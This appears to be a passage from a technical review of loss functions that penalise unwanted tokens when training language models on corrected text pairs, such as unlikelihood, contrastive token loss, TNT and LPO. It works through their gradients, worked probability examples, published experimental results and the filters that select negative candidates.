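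| | Penalised token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, unlikelihood | 0.60 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Gradient, negated likelihood | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.7425 | 0.2475 |
| Gradient, unlikelihood | 0.01 | −0.0075 | −0.0025 |
| Gradient, negated likelihood | 0.99 | −0.7425 | −0.2475 |

As the penalised token's probability falls, the unlikelihood loss's gradient on the token's logit shrinks, while the negated likelihood's grows. At a probability of 0.01, the negated likelihood's gradient is 99 times as large.

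The two penalties push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength, because the unlikelihood gradient is the other penalty's gradient multiplied by pₖ/(1 − pₖ). Any penalty that depends only on pₖ also pushes in this direction. Changing the formula changes how hard and how long training pushes, but the other tokens always share the upward push in proportion to their probabilities.

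### The strongest rival gains most

The penalty raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, but the freed probability is not divided in the same proportion. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, one step of size 1 on the unlikelihood loss for the first token changes them to 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13. The second token was three times as likely as the third, but it gains about eight times as much probability. Its logit rises more, and because it starts with a higher probability, the same rise in its logit would also add more probability.

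If training continues in very small steps until the penalised token reaches 0.01, the second token ends at 0.95 and the third at 0.04. The third token gained a little at first and then lost more than half of its original probability, although training never penalised it. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves a more general result for a single negative update. As the step gets larger, the distribution over the remaining tokens moves further from the original one, and its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, never rises. The distribution keeps its shape only if the remaining tokens started out equally likely.

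The effect is worst when the penalised token is already improbable. Starting from the second case in the table, one step of size 1 on the negated likelihood changes the probabilities to 0.002, 0.83 and 0.17. The penalised token started at only 0.01, so nearly all of the second token's gain comes from the third token, which falls from 0.25 to 0.17. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole texts. With the unlikelihood loss, a step of the same size from the same starting point changes no probability by more than about 0.001.

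This difference matters because a rejected text often contains tokens that the model would hardly ever write, for instance when the text came from another model. The unlikelihood loss has almost no effect on such tokens, whereas negated likelihood penalises them most strongly and makes the model more certain of whatever it already preferred. That may explain why FIGA, which uses negated likelihood, did so badly when Guo and colleagues removed its probability cutoff.

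### When the replacement is known

The preferred text is certain to supply a replacement token only at the point where the two texts diverge. In the aspirin example, they diverge after "patient", where the preferred text has "doesn't" and the rejected text has "takes". The next token in the rejected text is "one", and penalising it frees probability that could go to any other token. The preferred text has no replacement for "one" because it never contains "patient takes".

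The table shows how each loss changes the logits at the divergence point. It uses the invented probabilities from earlier and adds "has", an unrelated word with probability 0.20. The last row shows a loss discussed below.

| Loss | "doesn't" (0.05) | "takes" (0.60) | "has" (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on "doesn't" | +0.95 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Unlikelihood on "takes" | +0.08 | −0.60 | +0.30 |
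| Both | +1.03 | −1.20 | +0.10 |
| DPO, without its common factor | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Contrastive token loss | +0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |

With both terms, "has" gains slightly although neither text contains it. Welleck and colleagues showed that this depends on the penalised token's probability. If the penalty has weight α, the logits of unrelated tokens rise while that probability is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 at equal weights, and fall when it is below. Tuan and Wang showed that DPO, by contrast, barely affects unrelated tokens when the model's predictions in the two texts are similar. At the divergence point the predictions are identical, so the DPO terms for unrelated tokens cancel exactly.

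### Contrastive token learning

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, made the rise of unrelated tokens their main objection to unlikelihood training. They divide the vocabulary into the correct token, the negative candidates and the irrelevant tokens, and point out that the unlikelihood loss promotes the irrelevant ones. They also found a problem with several candidates at one position. The gradient for each candidate is then its probability multiplied by

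1 − Σ p′/(1 − p′)

where the sum runs over the other candidates. With candidates at 0.7 and 0.1, this factor is −1.33 for the weaker one, so the penalty raises its logit. The problem affects Welleck and colleagues' first rule, which makes every earlier token a candidate. It cannot arise with masks such as SALT's, which penalise at most one token per position.

Their alternative compares the candidates with the correct token directly:

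log( 1 + Σ exp( z(candidate) − z(correct) ) )

No other logit appears in this loss, so the gradient for the irrelevant tokens' logits is zero, but their probabilities can still change. In the aspirin example, one step of size 1 raises the combined probability of all words other than "takes" and "doesn't" from 0.35 to 0.49, because lowering "takes" frees more probability than "doesn't" gains at first. However, the irrelevant words now gain in proportion to their old probabilities, so the most probable ones no longer get an extra advantage.

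In 2022, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles and measured how much its continuations repeated themselves:

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 50.9% | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| With unlikelihood on earlier tokens | 33.9% | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| With unlikelihood on generated repeats too | 14.4% | 18.9 | 27.4 |
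| With the contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

The contrastive loss almost eliminated repetition, but it more than doubled the perplexity of short passages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss's form, because the contrastive version used only the previous 60 tokens as candidates. Human judges comparing continuations with little repetition preferred the contrastive model to the stronger unlikelihood model by 48% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

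The penalty on generated repeats worked only with a low learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, the model wrote strings of unrelated words, and one description of a fish ended in dozens of copies of "chin". Even at the lower rate, the chosen word was only slightly more probable than the others late in the model's continuations. The same gradient could cause both this flattening and squeezing, though they look like opposites. The penalty fell on words the model had just chosen, which were its most probable ones. Each time training lowered the probability of the top word, another word became the most probable and was penalised next, which would flatten the distribution.

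### Specifying the new distribution

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, tackled the problem by stating where the freed probability should go. Their method, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), sets the unwanted token's probability to zero and scales up the others equally:

p_new(token) = 0 for an unwanted token, and p_old(token) / (1 − p_old(unwanted)) for the rest

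In the three-token example, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions that exclude the unwanted token, this one is closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions a and b, this is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(token) · log( a(token) / b(token) )

It is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart.

The method needs no preferred text. Someone marks the unwanted tokens in the model's own outputs, then a frozen copy of the original model computes p_old at every position. The loss at a marked token is the divergence between p_new and the current model's distribution. At every other token, p_old replaces p_new in the loss, which keeps the model as it was.

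At a marked position, TNT and the unlikelihood loss start with the same gradient. The gradient of TNT's loss, KL(p_new‖p), is p − p_new, which is 0.60, −0.45 and −0.15 in the example. The two gradients differ after the first step because TNT's target stays fixed. If the second token's probability rises above 0.75, TNT lowers it again, whereas the unlikelihood loss keeps raising it until the penalised token has no probability left.

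Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. In one task, the model summarised BBC articles from XSum, and a program marked names in the summaries that did not appear in the article. In the other, it replied to online comments, and a classifier marked toxic phrases. They compared TNT with two baselines that used the ordinary loss on unmarked tokens. On marked tokens, one baseline used negated likelihood and the other used unlikelihood. The next table compares models that cut the unwanted behaviour by at least 75%. BLEU measures how closely the new outputs match the original model's, and the last two columns count obvious defects.

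| Task and loss | BLEU | Outputs with unwanted content | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, original model | 100 | 21.3% | 76 | 0 |
| Negated likelihood | 32.8 | 3.1% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 50.3 | 3.4% | 127 | 324 |
| TNT on marked tokens only | 49.2 | 3.7% | 99 | 67 |
| Replies, original model | 100 | 8.2% | 16 | 4 |
| Negated likelihood | 13.6 | 1.8% | 287 | 136 |
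| Unlikelihood | 37.1 | 1.7% | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT on marked tokens only | 39.2 | 1.9% | 23 | 1 |
| TNT on all tokens | 60.2 | 1.0% | 21 | 3 |

With negated likelihood, one summary about an airline ended in a long string of "the". With unlikelihood, the reply "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll" became "I'm sorry, but I'm not a ?? inbot", while a version of TNT replaced "troll" with "joker".

The rows for TNT on marked tokens only are the most informative because that version, like the unlikelihood baseline, uses the ordinary loss on all other tokens. Changing the loss on the marked tokens alone removed most of the stray question marks. For the replies, the unlikelihood run also had a learning rate ten times higher, which may account for some of the difference, but for the summaries the rates were equal. For the replies, the larger gain in BLEU came from using the original model's full distribution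 as the target at every other position.

The logit gradients don't fully explain the question marks, because they imply that freed probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely, and "??" never occurred in the original summaries. T5's tokenizer displays its placeholder for unknown text as "??", so the question marks are probably that placeholder. Its probability likely rose because training also changes the hidden embedding h. As in likelihood displacement, moving h away from the penalised token's list W can raise the probability of a token that was never a plausible alternative.

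TNT was less successful when Zhang and colleagues tried to make a large reduction in invented names on a larger model. On the one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, it preserved the original summaries better than the baselines for reductions of up to 50%, but struggled to go beyond that. The baselines achieved larger reductions, though with many more obvious defects. On T5, too, the versions that changed the model least could not reach the largest reductions.

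The method also takes more memory and compute to train, because the original model has to stay loaded and process every training example. The finished model takes no extra compute to run. Someone also has to mark individual tokens, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unmarked words similar to the marked ones could become more common. This follows from TNT's target. If a model gives one wrong dose a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and only the first is marked, TNT aims to raise the second to 0.75. TNT does not use a preferred text, which would supply the right dose.

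TNT also worked better on the model's own outputs, which concentrate training on the contexts the model actually produces, than on comments that people had written and marked. This is relevant to pairs in which another model wrote the rejected text. Zhang and colleagues also found it useful to include positions after a marked token. A model that had learned to avoid the token would never reach those positions, but including them helped keep the model close to the original.

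### Training on nothing but the differences

Both baselines in those experiments used the ordinary loss on the unmarked tokens. When Zhang and colleagues removed that loss, the model produced only disfluent text after a few training steps. They note that He and Glass also could not preserve a dialogue model's performance without positive examples. Yao and colleagues' runs with unlikelihood alone did not collapse in this way, possibly because their loss on the model's note also rewards the words that the editor kept.

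The preferred text gives a penalty some positive counterpart, but if training uses only its differing tokens, nothing directly protects the rest of the language. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) tested this on program code. Its method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), starts from SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model and divides each text's log-probability by its length. LPO uses difflib to find the differing tokens and applies SimPO's comparison only to them:

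Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · Σ log p(differing tokens of y⁺) − (β / |y⁻|) · Σ log p(differing tokens of y⁻)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σ log p(shared tokens of y⁺)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a text, and γ is a margin that Δ should exceed. The last term is the ordinary loss on the rest of the preferred text, which includes, before the code, an explanation of the security problem.

Each penalised token gets a push proportional to 1 − p, as with negated likelihood, but a shared factor weakens all the pushes as Δ grows. The settings were β = 10 and γ = 5.4, and differing tokens made up about 16% of an insecure program on average. With these values, the factor would fall to half its maximum only when the insecure program's differing tokens had an average probability of about 3%, even if the model were already certain of all the differing tokens in the secure program.

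The training data consisted of nearly 10,000 Python tasks, each with an insecure and a secure program written by GPT-4o. All models first had ordinary fine-tuning on the secure programs. The table shows the share of programs with at least one security problem on the Security Eval benchmark, and the share of HumanEvalX programming problems that the model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Insecure: fine-tuning | Insecure: SimPO | Insecure: LPO | Solved: fine-tuning | Solved: SimPO | Solved: LPO |
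|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 38.9% |

SimPO on the whole programs barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, whereas LPO cut the share of insecure programs by 29% to 64% relative to fine-tuning. LPO beat SimPO in 15 of 16 comparisons across four security benchmarks and four models. But the methods differed in more than the masks. SimPO ran with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a much weaker setting, and without the ordinary loss on shared tokens, and LPO needed a higher learning rate. A fair test of the masks would keep these other factors the same.

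Removing parts of the method from StarCoder2-7B showed what the ordinary loss on shared tokens contributes:

| Variant | Insecure programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the loss on shared tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without the written explanation | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without fine-tuning beforehand | 12.1% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |

Without the loss on shared tokens, the model looked safer but solved far fewer problems. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that such models write incoherent or unparseable code, which a security analyser may accept as secure. The published rate excludes programs that the analysers couldn't process, so the improvement to 8.0% probably comes partly from code that parses but does little.

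This run also used the weaker values of β and γ. At these values, the shared factor falls to half its maximum while the insecure tokens still have an average probability of about 20%, so the change in settings probably did not cause the damage. The likelihood term gives only partial protection. Removing the written explanation hurt programming ability more, and Mistral-7B lost 8.4 points on HumanEvalX even with the full method. On a second programming benchmark, MBXP, LPO scored below ordinary fine-tuning for all four models.

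SafeCoder stayed fluent with no loss on shared tokens, but He and colleagues also trained it on many ordinary instruction examples. Together with the TNT result, this suggests that a penalty needs some positive training alongside it, which can use the same texts or other data.

### Softer penalties

Another remedy is to weaken the penalty where it would damage ordinary language. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that the unlikelihood loss is harshest on punctuation and other tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, but its gradient for any one logit does not, although they say that it explodes and Tuan and Wang use similar language. The gradient is p for the penalised token and adds up to −p for the others. It is therefore largest on the tokens the model is most certain of, which is a problem because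 those tokens are nearly always right.

Pei and colleagues pass the unlikelihood loss through a logistic function, which turns it into 1/(2 − p). A simpler option is to penalise the probability p itself, which gives the gradient that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives for a negative reward. The table compares how strongly each penalty lowers the logit of the penalised token:

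| Penalty | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.60 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| log p | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| p | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1/(2 − p) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |

The last two weaken when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, so they leave punctuation alone and stop penalising a token once it is improbable. But they also barely correct an error to which the model gives a probability close to 1, and such an error is the most likely to appear in its output.

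Pei and colleagues combined their penalty with a gate, which applies it only to tokens that become more likely when the model is told to reason badly, and a KL term, which keeps the model near its original predictions. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points respectively. These gains come from the whole method, so they can't be credited to the softer penalty alone. They also used no corrected texts, so they tested the penalty in a different setting from training on edits.

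Giving the unlikelihood loss a small weight is the simplest protection. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions and added a lightly weighted unlikelihood loss on every token of 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model gave high probability. They hoped to move probability from wrong reasoning to potentially correct alternatives. The models remained capable, but with the extra loss their average first-attempt accuracy fell from 26.2% to 25.6% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the one with 7 billion. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model was slightly more accurate with the penalty (29.0%) than without it (28.4%).

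A reward for entropy, meant to prevent squeezing by keeping the model's distribution spread out, can penalise a correct word just because the model is confident of it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* shows that such a reward lowers the probability of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense.

### Effects on correct uses of the same token

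The loss penalises "daily" only after "patient takes one aspirin", but the model doesn't store a separate probability for each context. Only the hidden embedding h depends on the context, while the token's list W is the same everywhere. One step on the unlikelihood loss changes the penalised token's W by −η · p · h, where η is the size of the step. In another context, with embedding h′, the token's logit therefore changes by

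−η · p · (h · h′)

If h · h′ is half of h · h, the token's logit falls half as much in the second context as in the one where the penalty applied. Razin and colleagues found that these inner products are nearly always positive, so this part of the update should make a penalised token less likely almost everywhere. The rest of the network also changes, which could strengthen or offset the effect.

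Ordinary training on correct uses counteracts this, but only after some damage has occurred. If "daily" has a probability of 0.99 in a correct sentence, the ordinary loss raises its logit by only 0.01 per unit step. This increase grows as the probability falls, until it balances the penalty. Tokens that seldom appear in the positive examples are less protected. SALT's replay of old data and TNT's loss on unmarked tokens both supply more of these correct uses.

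There is only indirect evidence that penalising a token where it is wrong also makes a model avoid it where it is right. In Yao and colleagues' test, training with unlikelihood alone reduced the use of words that editors had added about as much as words they had removed. That fits such an effect, but the counts don't compare wrong and right uses of the same word. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* raises the concern that a model might avoid `os.popen`, a Python function that runs system commands, even when a task needs it. Its error analysis found that models used more complicated wrapper functions in place of simpler ones from risky libraries, but it did not measure how often they avoided a function that was the right choice. A direct test would count how often a model uses a penalised token where it is correct, before and after training.

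## Filters on negative candidates

A penalty can make a token less likely even where it is correct, so it should apply only to tokens that were wrong. But comparing two texts also marks many harmless tokens. Developers can remove some of these from the mask, or drop whole pairs from the training data. SALT does both, while SafeCoder only drops pairs.

### SALT's two filters

Independently written reference notes differ from the model's notes in 45.59% of their tokens on average. To keep training on such pairs stable, Yao and colleagues added two steps after the sequence alignment:

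1. Penalise a differing token of the rejected text only if it is next to another differing token.
2. Drop the pair if more than 60% of the rejected text's tokens still count as changed.

They reason that isolated differing tokens are often punctuation or plural endings, while longer runs are more likely to be important errors such as invented facts. Together, the two steps reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed 21.38% of the data.

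Yao and colleagues don't say how much each step contributed, but the figures set a limit. Even if every token had changed in every dropped pair, the remaining pairs would still have averaged

(45.59 − 21.38) / (100 − 21.38) ≈ 31%

changed tokens. The token filter must account for the rest of the fall, from at least 31% to 19%. If these figures give every pair equal weight, it unmarked more than a third of the differing tokens in the pairs that remained.

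### What the token filter does to a one-token error

Yao and colleagues illustrate the first step with a mask of unchanged tokens, in which 0 marks a differing token:

before: [1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1]
after: [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1]

The second token differs but both its neighbours match, so the filter changes its 0 to a 1. The fifth and sixth tokens also differ, but they are next to each other, so they keep their penalty. In the mask of changed tokens, the filter makes the opposite correction, from 1 to 0.

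According to the printed description, the filter makes SALT reward the isolated token as if the editor had approved it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.6, its loss term changes from −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 to −log 0.6 = 0.51. A gradient of size 0.40 now pushes the token's logit up, where before one of size 0.60 pushed it down. In the aspirin example, "takes" and "one" are adjacent and keep their penalty, but SALT would reward "daily" after "patient takes one aspirin".

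Rewarding a stray comma does little harm. A wrong number, a negation or a drug name can also be a single token, however:

| Rejected text | Preferred text | Token that the filter turns from penalised to rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Take 20 mg daily | Take 10 mg daily | 20 |
| Patient has no pain | Patient has pain | no |
| Continue aspirin daily | Continue warfarin daily | aspirin |

In each of these pairs, the filter removes the only penalty, and SALT trains on the whole rejected text as a second good example. Training on the preferred text still raises the probability of the right word at the same position, so it competes with training on the wrong one. Suppose that after "Take" the model gives the wrong dose, "20", a probability of 0.6 and the correct dose, "10", a probability of 0.3. Training at this position pushes the logit of "20" down by 1.20 without the filter but only 0.20 with it.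 With the filter and equal weights, the push stops when each dose has a probability of one half.

Which errors avoid the penalty depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. When an edit changes 1024 to 2048 and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the differing 1 and 2 in 1024 are both isolated, so the filter makes SALT reward all four digits of the unsafe key length. If the tokenizer split 1024 into "10" and "24", the two differing tokens would be adjacent and SALT would still penalize them. Long, rare drug names usually take several tokens, so they keep their penalty more often than short, common ones.

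Such errors matter most in pairs with high overlap, where an isolated token is often the entire correction. The clinicians' real edits, for example, changed less than one token in ten on average. In a heavily rewritten pair, an isolated token is more likely to be incidental, and the penalty usually still applies to some longer runs. Yao and colleagues describe the filters for independently written references, so the problem may not affect their results on real edits. To use the token filter on light edits, one could set both masks to zero for isolated tokens, so that SALT neither rewards nor penalises them. Exempting numbers and negations from the filter would keep the penalty on some of the worst errors.

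The pair filter can also discard serious mistakes. Notes on a patient's main complaint average about four words, so a note with three wrong words exceeds the 60% limit. If the model writes "sudden left leg pain" and the reference says "chronic lower back pain", the filter discards the whole pair, including the correct note.

### Results with independent references

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested SALT with such references on T5-small. They took 3,000 examples from the test set of each dataset (their clinical notes, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum), trained on them for 1,000 steps, and evaluated on the remaining test examples. They started from a model trained on clinical notes in the first experiment and on CNN/Daily Mail in the other two. "Old data" is a separate evaluation set drawn from the dataset the model was first trained on. All scores are ROUGE-1.

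| Training | Clinical notes | Clinical notes, old data | CNN/Daily Mail | CNN/Daily Mail, old data | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.01 | 36.07 | 36.44 | 36.99 | 17.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.09 | 36.14 | 36.97 | 37.29 | 26.56 |
| SALT | 36.57 | 36.28 | 37.59 | 38.17 | 27.03 |
| SALT with RSALT | 36.74 | 36.65 | 37.73 | 38.42 | 26.10 |

On the new data, SALT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.48, 0.62 and 0.47 points. Each score is an average over five random seeds, but Yao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this table. The starting model's differing scores on the old CNN/Daily Mail data are a reason for caution about gains of this size. It scores 36.99 in one experiment and 36.24 in the XSum experiment, although the paper describes the same model and evaluation set. On the medical terms in the clinical notes, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from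 58.15 to 57.55, while with SALT it was 58.12, so the penalty prevented a small loss but did not improve the score.

The paper reports no run without the filters, so their separate effect is unknown. RSALT also compares the model's notes with independent references, so its results probably depend on the filters too. A proper test would compare training runs with no filter, with each filter alone and with both.

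It would also need a run that drops the same number of pairs at random. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) includes a DPO baseline that removes 5% or 10% of the pairs at random, and another that removes the same share by lowest reward margin. Without a random baseline, a gain could come from training on fewer pairs rather than from which pairs the filter chose.

### How SafeCoder selects its pairs

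He and colleagues put far more effort into choosing pairs, and their masks then keep every differing token. They started from public code changes on GitHub, called commits. For each type of vulnerability, they searched the commit descriptions for a list of keywords. They excluded unsupported file types and any commit over their limit of 40 lines and two files.

They then ran CodeQL, which inspects code without executing it, on each project before and after the commit. A commit passed if CodeQL found a given type of vulnerability in the old version and none of that type in the new one.

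| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Public commits | over 145 million |
| Commits within the keyword and size limits | about 150,000 |
| Commits that CodeQL could analyse | about 25,000 |
| Verified fixes | 1,211 |
| Final training samples | 465 |

CodeQL failed on about five in six of the projects, usually because it could not find the libraries they needed. These failures were unrelated to the quality of the fixes. Of the commits CodeQL could analyse, only 4.9% passed. Some of the others may be real fixes that CodeQL doesn't recognise, but the low rate suggests that keywords and size limits alone would let in many irrelevant changes. The last step mainly reduced the number of samples for two types of vulnerability that dominated the data. He et al. also removed a few samples that CodeQL had probably misjudged and added ten for a type with too little variety.

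CodeQL verifies whole commits, but the training pairs are single functions. He and colleagues made a pair from every function that a verified commit changed, so a function that the programmer edited for some other reason can still get in. For models specialised in code, they also duplicated samples for each combination of vulnerability type and programming language that had fewer than 20, until it had 20. A bad pair that was the only sample for its combination would therefore appear 20 times. CodeQL also judged the trained models' programs, so the tests can't reveal mistakes that it makes both there and when verifying commits.

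He and colleagues trained two models without the 465 new samples, which left 803 hand-checked pairs from the earlier SVEN work:

| Model | Secure code, without new data | Secure code, with new data | HumanEval, without new data | HumanEval, with new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 74.1% | 92.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 69.2% | 90.9% | 44.6% | 46.1% |

This drop in security is larger than the drop from removing the masks or the unlikelihood loss. But the test compares training with and without the new data, so it doesn't measure the effect of filtering. The older pairs cover 9 types of vulnerability in two languages, and the combined set covers 25 types in six. He and colleagues also designed 42 of their 60 test tasks to match the types and languages in the new data. A model trained without any security fixes in Java or Ruby would probably do worse on those tasks, however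 carefully its other examples were filtered.

To isolate the effect of the filtering, an experiment would have to replace the verified pairs with the same number of unverified ones, of the same types and in the same languages. The closest evidence is that SVEN's security dropped when He and Vechev trained it on unchecked pairs. This supports checking, though SVEN uses a different loss.

Verified data didn't help on every task either. With the new samples, StarCoder-1B went from 0% to 99% or 100% secure on several tasks in Ruby, Java and Python. But it fell from 100% to 5% on a database query in Go and from 93% to 3% on hashing a password in Python. It also fell from 81% to 24% on generating an encryption key in Go, although the new data included three Go examples of weak encryption. These drops come from one small model, and He and colleagues don't explain them.

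### Filters for DPO

SALT's pair filter drops pairs that differ too much. Razin and colleagues instead dropped pairs whose hidden embeddings were too similar for DPO training. Each filter suits its loss, because high overlap makes the masks for a penalty more reliable, while similar embeddings can cause likelihood displacement in DPO.

Their filter uses the CHES score, which they normalised to avoid selecting pairs by length. With A⁺ and A⁻ as the average hidden embeddings of the preferred and rejected texts, the score is

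A⁺ · A⁻ − A⁺ · A⁺

Suppose A⁺ is (3, 1), an invented value. A near copy with A⁻ = (3, 1.1) scores 10.1 − 10 = 0.1, and a different text with A⁻ = (1, 2) scores 5 − 10 = −5. The filter keeps the lowest scores, so it keeps the different text. If the vectors A⁺ and A⁻ have the same norm, the score is at most zero, and is zero only when they are identical. Light corrections should therefore be among the first pairs the filter discards.

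In the refusal experiment described earlier, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, refusals dropped as they had on the full data.

Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues also trained on the two same-type groups separately, and refusals fell both times. The filter may have worked largely by selecting pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer, and selecting on those labels directly might work as well. In that data, pairs with similar embeddings often differed little in safety. By contrast, when one text corrects a dose in the other, the two are almost identical but the error may be dangerous.

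Other DPO filters are based directly on answer quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) drops pairs whose safety scores are too close or whose preferred answer is unsafe. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops pairs whose scores are equal or whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. *P²-DPO* (2026) computes the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities under the reference model and keeps the central 95% of pairs.

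### Scoring pairs by distance and quality

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine quality and similarity in one score. They argue that a good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + d + 1 )

Here r is the reward margin, a reward model's score for the preferred text minus its score for the rejected text. The edit distance e counts the token changes needed to turn one text into the other, and d is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The logistic function σ keeps a very large reward margin from dominating the score.

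This formula strongly favours light corrections. In pairs of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers, e averaged 427 and d averaged 32. For "Take 20 mg daily" and "Take 10 mg daily", e is 1. With the invented probabilities from earlier, the words after "Take" have a combined probability of 0.60 · 0.90 · 0.40 = 0.216 in the first text and 0.30 · 0.95 · 0.60 = 0.171 in the second, so d is log(0.216 / 0.171) = 0.23. With the same reward margin, the dose pair would score about 200 times as high as a pair with those average values, because its denominator is 2.23 instead of 460. But if the reward model gives the wrong dose the same reward as the right one, the dose pair's score is zero.

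Huang and Goyal trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on various sets of pairs and measured how much each improved on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. The improvement correlated at 0.59 with the average DCRM of the training set, at 0.43 with the reward margin alone, and at −0.51 with edit distance alone. On a second chat test, MT-Bench, the correlation with DCRM was only 0.20.

They also used the score to choose pairs from a pool of existing answers. In one test, every pair had one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. The table gives the trained models' win rates against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

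| How the pairs were chosen | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| One answer from each source | 14.13% | 20.01% |
| Largest reward margin | 16.20% | 21.72% |
| Highest DCRM | 16.82% | 24.53% |

Taking distance into account added 0.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, but choosing pairs by distance alone works poorly. When Llama-2 trained on pairs of its own answers, its win rate was 22.41% with the full score and 14.81% without the reward margin. Huang and Goyal explain that the closest pairs lack useful differences as well as distracting ones.

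These results say little about one-word corrections. The pairs that DCRM selected still averaged between 197 and 458 token edits, and all the training used DPO. Nobody has shown that the score's preference for small distances holds down to a single token, where likelihood displacement may be a greater risk. The filters would treat the dose pair quite differently:

| Filter | Designed for | Drops pairs with | Dose pair |
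|---|---|---|---|
| SALT's pair filter | Masked penalty | Over 60% changed tokens | Keeps it |
| Normalised CHES | DPO | Similar hidden embeddings | Probably drops it |
| DCRM | DPO | Little gain in quality for the distance | Keeps it if the reward model detects the error |

### Edits of taste

A model can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected texts, including a difference in style. Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B always wrote the preferred answer and Mistral-7B the rejected one. The model then used more emojis and bold text, as Gemma does, and its unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%.

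People's edits contain such differences too. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited machine-written text to match their own style. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and others changed "assistance" to "help", removed dashes or added contractions. Some edits may have introduced typos, which training on the preferred text with an ordinary loss would teach the model to repeat.

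A filter based on overlap can't distinguish edits made for personal preference from corrections. Changing "cozy" to "comfortable" and changing "20" to "10" both replace one word and can produce the same mask. SALT's token filter would remove both penalties, and a loss without that filter would apply both. Penalising "cozy" trains the model to avoid a good word because one person disliked it.

The same user can make some edits out of preference and others to fix mistakes. *PePe* (2022) trained a system on users' corrections of machine translations into Korean. In its examples, the system keeps terms such as "preset load" in English, which is a preference. It also fixes a mistake by choosing the right meaning of a Korean word that can mean either "official building" or "article".

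Yao and colleagues recommend separating edits that correct errors from edits that reflect a user's preferences. Corrections suit training that improves the model for everyone, while preference edits suit a version for one user. Their training edits came from only seven doctors, so one doctor's habits could shape a noticeable part of the data. ROUGE doesn't separate corrections from preferences, because a model that copies a doctor's favourite phrases scores higher against that doctor's notes.

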